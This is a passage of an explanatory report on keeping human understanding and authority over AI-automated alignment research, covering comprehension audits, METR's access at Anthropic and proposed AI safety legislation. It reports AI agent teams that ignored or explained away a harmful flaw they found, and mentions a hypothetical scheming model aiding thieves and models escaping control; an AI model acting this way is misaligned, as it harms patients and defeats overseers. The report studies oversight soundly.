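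Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data and discover that it missed sick patients. When an agent in a team did discover this, it was more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to about four points. The same behaviour appeared in the news task but explained less of the gap.

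Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. Having agents review each other's code made little difference, even when the reviewers were told to consider safety. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program also made little difference. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two strongest models. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and one coder became safety lead, with authority to change any file. Having a safety lead made the team more likely to test the program and fix the problems it found. The written requirements did not have this effect, but they seemed to make the agents more cautious.

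Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and none of the tasks was alignment research. But a research team could easily divide its work the same way. For the honesty study, one agent might write the impossible tasks, another train the model and a third score the answers. Each could do its part well while none noticed that the phrase "grading script" appeared in both the training data and the test. A safety lead would look for such problems. The company could test the arrangement by planting an error that nobody can see without comparing two agents' work.

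## Keeping human understanding and authority over the work

An AI agent acting as safety lead might notice the repeated phrase, but a person still has to decide whether to believe the corrected result. That person must understand the research well enough to question it, and people who hand more and more work to AI may gradually lose that understanding. The loss might not show up in their company's records, because people can approve work they do not understand.

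### When people stop doing the work themselves

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about industrial plants where machines had taken over routine control and people watched for faults and stepped in to handle them. Stepping in takes skill, and skill fades without practice, so the more reliable the machinery is, the less prepared its operators are when it fails. Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned by running them by hand, and that their successors would lack this experience. Alignment research may be at a similar point, since researchers at Anthropic still wrote most of their code by hand at the beginning of 2025.

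In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers, most of them junior, coding tasks that used an unfamiliar Python library, and randomly chose who could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI to test what they had learned. Developers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The AI users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily have been chance.

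Developers who had the assistant write everything typically scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain the code or the ideas behind it scored 65% or more. This suggests that a company could preserve some of its researchers' understanding by changing how they work with AI.

The experiment measured what people learned in one sitting, so it does not show that experienced researchers forget what they know. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in other controlled experiments, where AI help often improved people's work but left their unaided ability unchanged or reduced. It also notes that nobody has proved that AI is eroding learning at scale. The experiments are too small to prove this, and companies' records of AI use reveal little about what staff have learned.

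Some people at AI companies say they already understand or check less of the work themselves. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote an Anthropic employee who described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff had no real choice but to ask one copy of the model Astra to read what another had written, and that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

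These are only a few people's remarks, but Bodkin and colleagues also found a change in public code. They compared AI projects from 224 organisations in the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Human reviewers still looked at about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but their comments per line fell to 46% of the earlier rate on those changes, and to 36% on changes where AI had helped.

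Reviewers may have been working as hard as before. If they wrote the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the comment rate would fall to about 35% of its earlier level (1/2.83). Comments are also only a rough measure of attention, because a reviewer can read code carefully and have nothing to say. Still, a reviewer with nearly three times as much code to read has less time for each part of it.

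### Approval without understanding

Many proposals for controlling AI rely on human approval. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China and Western countries, issued a consensus statement in Beijing. Under the statement, AI systems would need "explicit human approval and assistance" to copy or improve themselves.

A company could satisfy these words without anyone understanding the improvement. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work. This corresponds to grade 4 on Epoch AI's scale, so a person still approved the results and might count the original request as assistance. Bodkin and colleagues argue that such approval is meaningless unless the person understands the work.

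Human supervision may shrink further. In July, Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption and placed Anthropic on step 3, "pushing toward 4". At step 4, Claude itself starts most of the agents, hundreds or thousands of which run at once, while people set the overall aim and look only at exceptions. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither step includes any check on whether people understand what the agents produced.

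### How a comprehension audit works

To fill this gap, Bodkin and colleagues propose **comprehension audits**, in which the people responsible for a piece of research have to explain it to independent examiners. If they can't, the company has to stop using the research until they can. The audit resembles a thesis defence and examines the team's understanding rather than the research itself, which the technical checks on results cover.

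Suppose the company in the earlier honesty example wants to use its new training method on its next model. The auditors are technical experts who have spent about two weeks learning how the company works. They follow its research and choose "contributions" to examine, which are meaningful units of work such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution may involve hundreds of agents, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it.

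The auditors can do only a limited number of audits, so they select some contributions at random and others because they are important or unusual, or show signs that nobody has read them. For instance, the records might show that a researcher approved a long report within seconds of receiving it. The auditors read the code, the results and the records of decisions before they tell the team anything. They then call a meeting at short notice so that the team has little time to study.

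The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. The researchers may use software to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They also have to say if they learned something only after approving the work. How deeply they need to understand something depends on the subject. The table illustrates this with possible questions about the honesty method.

| Required depth | What it covers | Possible question |
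|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and how the team did the research | Why does "grading script" appear throughout the training data? |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results | What happened on tasks without that phrase? |
| Limited | The model's inner workings and the root causes of its behaviour | What changed inside the model to make it more honest? |

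The researchers would not have to answer the last question, since it might be that nobody in the field knows the answer. At least one researcher must be able to give an adequate answer for each important part of the first two levels, but no single person has to know everything. The auditors may use AI to prepare, but they have to justify their grades from their own understanding.

A team passes if its understanding is acceptable throughout. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if a gap in its understanding is in a less important area or appeared because an expert left. It fails if it lacks one critical piece of knowledge or if its understanding of an important area is generally weak.

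After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including releases to its own staff. An executive takes responsibility for closing the gap, and the auditors check that the team has closed it before the pause ends. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. A team that does not hold the meeting in time is put on hold until it does.

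Researchers or their managers can appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a new examination would give the researchers more time to prepare. The pause continues during the appeal so that a company can't appeal against every failure and release its model before the board decides.

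### How many audits are enough

A company can't audit every contribution, but a fairly small random sample can reveal a widespread loss of understanding. Suppose a share *q* of all contributions would fail. One random audit has a probability of 1 − *q* of choosing a contribution that would pass, so the probability that *n* audits all do so is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Therefore

probability of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

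If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits give

1 − 0.75<sup>17</sup> ≈ 99%

Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits needed for other cases:

| Share that would fail | For a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen passes in a row would be only partly reassuring, because there would still be about a 5% chance of this result if one contribution in six would fail. The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If a quarter of contributions would fail and auditors recognise only half of those failures, 17 audits have a 90% chance of finding one, and the company needs 35 to reach 99%.

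Random audits are also a poor way to find one particular mistake. If a company produces 1,000 contributions in a quarter, 17 random audits have a 1.7% chance of including the most important one. Auditors therefore need to choose some contributions deliberately, and a company should not treat a good result from the random sample as approval of the rest.

### What a passing grade leaves open

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits. Two auditors would work about 1,000 hours in total, and the company's staff would spend about 150 hours, mostly in meetings (22 meetings × 4 people × 1.5 hours = 132). This is little time for a large AI company, but it leaves out the main burden, which is also much of the audits' purpose: researchers who expect an audit will have to spend more time reading what their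 agents produce, and the company may have to run fewer agents.

Researchers could try to rehearse their answers, but short notice and follow-up questions make this harder. Bodkin and colleagues include a fictional example in which a team answers general questions about its design well but fails when the auditors ask for more detail. In another, a team that took a shortcut to meet a deadline passes because it understands the shortcut and what it put off. Real auditors may disagree about such cases, so one aim of the pilot is for them to agree on at least 90% of ratings before they confer.

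A more serious limitation is that a team can understand its work perfectly and still be wrong. The proposed grading rules explicitly exclude errors of scientific judgement from failures of comprehension, so a team that could explain ten papers might pass even if all ten relied on the same false theory. The audit also does not require researchers to know the root causes of a model's behaviour, which they would need to know to rule out scheming. Requiring more would be unreasonable, since everyone would fail, but these limits make a passing grade weak evidence that the model is aligned.

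Some people would therefore rather rely on AI reviewers, which might find more errors than people do. Bodkin and colleagues think people should have to understand the work until there is a strong safety case for dropping that requirement. Someone would still have to judge that safety case, which would be hard for people who no longer understood the research.

An audit could also create a moral crumple zone if the company blamed researchers for not understanding work it had given them no time to read. To prevent this, under the proposal, companies could not punish individuals for the result, and an executive would be responsible for correcting it. But a team whose project stops will know who gave the poor answer, so researchers may still fear giving one despite the ban.

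### Who could hold authority

An audit shows whether people understand a piece of research, but someone needs the authority to act on the findings. At least four decisions matter: which questions the AI works on, whether to accept its results, whether to use a new model, and when to stop. A company could leave all four to its researchers or divide them among several groups.

| Who decides | What they are well placed to do | What weakens their authority |
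|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Choose useful questions and notice odd results early | They want their projects to succeed, and the company controls their careers |
| An internal board | Compare work from different teams and act quickly | It answers to executives who may want to release the model |
| Outside evaluators | Judge the evidence without a stake in the release | The company may control their access, pay and publications |
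| Government | Compel access and apply one rule to every company | It may act slowly or lack technical staff |

Researchers are well placed to set most questions because they know what the evidence leaves unclear. But they might not ask a question whose answer could delay their own model, so outside evaluators should be able to add questions. Someone who did not produce a result should decide whether to accept it. A comprehension audit could give that person grounds to refuse a result that nobody on the team can explain.

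Authority over a new model has to begin before its public release. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI used Mythos and GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing them, and that recent incidents involved models that were not publicly available. If a regulator can examine a model only when the company wants to sell it, the model may already have helped build its successor.

If several groups share the power to stop a release, its effect depends on whether any one of them can use it or all must agree. Suppose researchers, an internal board and outside evaluators each recognise a dangerous model 60% of the time and wrongly object to a safe one 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If any one of them can stop the release, they will stop 94% of dangerous models (1 − 0.4<sup>3</sup>) and 27% of safe ones (1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>). If all three have to agree, they will stop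 only 22% of dangerous models (0.6<sup>3</sup>) and almost no safe ones.

A company that fears a catastrophe more than a delay should therefore let any one group stop the work. But if all three groups rely on the same AI-written assessment, they will probably make the same mistakes, and sharing the power will help much less. At least one group needs its own access to the evidence.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

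METR had such access in 2026, when its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

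METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. The estimate was based on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

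Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and used that right heavily. But METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where they have to take METR's word, which is better than relying on a report with unmarked gaps.

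The access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the company's public August report described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

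Even a difference as small as that between 1.97 and two matters when a company sets thresholds for its own behaviour. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could publish its disagreement, but doing so does not stop a model from being used.

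Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators employee-level access. Bodkin and colleagues observe that neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand the research. The evaluators could do this well because they would already know the company's systems and could see its work in progress.

### A wait before a model helps build the next

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes putting some of these arrangements into law, with legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

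The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). It has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 30 November 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

A longer wait gives people time to learn more. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, so it would fit within 90 days. If two trained auditors were already at the company and together completed two comprehension audits a week, they could do about 17 in 60 days but only four in 14. If a quarter of the contributions behind the new model would fail an audit, four random audits would have a 68% chance of finding a failure, and 17 would have a 99% chance.

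Another weakness of a fixed wait is that it ends on schedule even if nobody has learned anything. When a comprehension audit is failed, the pause lasts until people can explain the work. Bodkin and colleagues say that no existing proposal for slowing AI development requires evidence of such understanding before work continues. A law could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum wait and extending it for any model whose developers had failed an audit.

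Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to benefit itself.

Other critics think Anthropic has asked for too little. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's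 control. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies".

The word "imminent" would be especially hard to apply to scheming. If evaluators found that nobody at a company could explain why its safety assessment was reliable, they would have a good reason to delay the model, but they could not show that it was about to hurt anyone. The draft would also let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator who hoped to be hired again might still hesitate to give bad news.

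### Evaluators inside the company, with government power

A stronger proposal would have the government do the evaluations. On 19 November three members of Congress, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, and a discussion draft followed. The Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says that AI companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

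Under the draft described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow the Center to ban fully automated AI research.

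The rule's effect would depend largely on how officials defined meaningful oversight. If they required only a signature, a company could comply as easily as it could with the 2024 statement. Officials could instead require the people who sign to explain the work, and comprehension audits would be one way to enforce that.

The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. In the earlier example of a scheming model that let thieves into a hospital's records, the patients might have a claim against the developer even if its contract protected it from claims by the hospital. Liability gives a company a financial reason to understand its models, but a court can act only after the harm, so liability can't replace the power to stop a release.

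Two other bills before Congress would have independent organisations do the testing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. In a September letter, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate to have the government, not AI companies, set the standards and to make independent audits mandatory. None of the three bills is law. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

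Hashim and colleagues regard delay as the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would do so only after 18 months. Even if the act became law in January 2027, those measures would not begin until July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for having an automated AI researcher.
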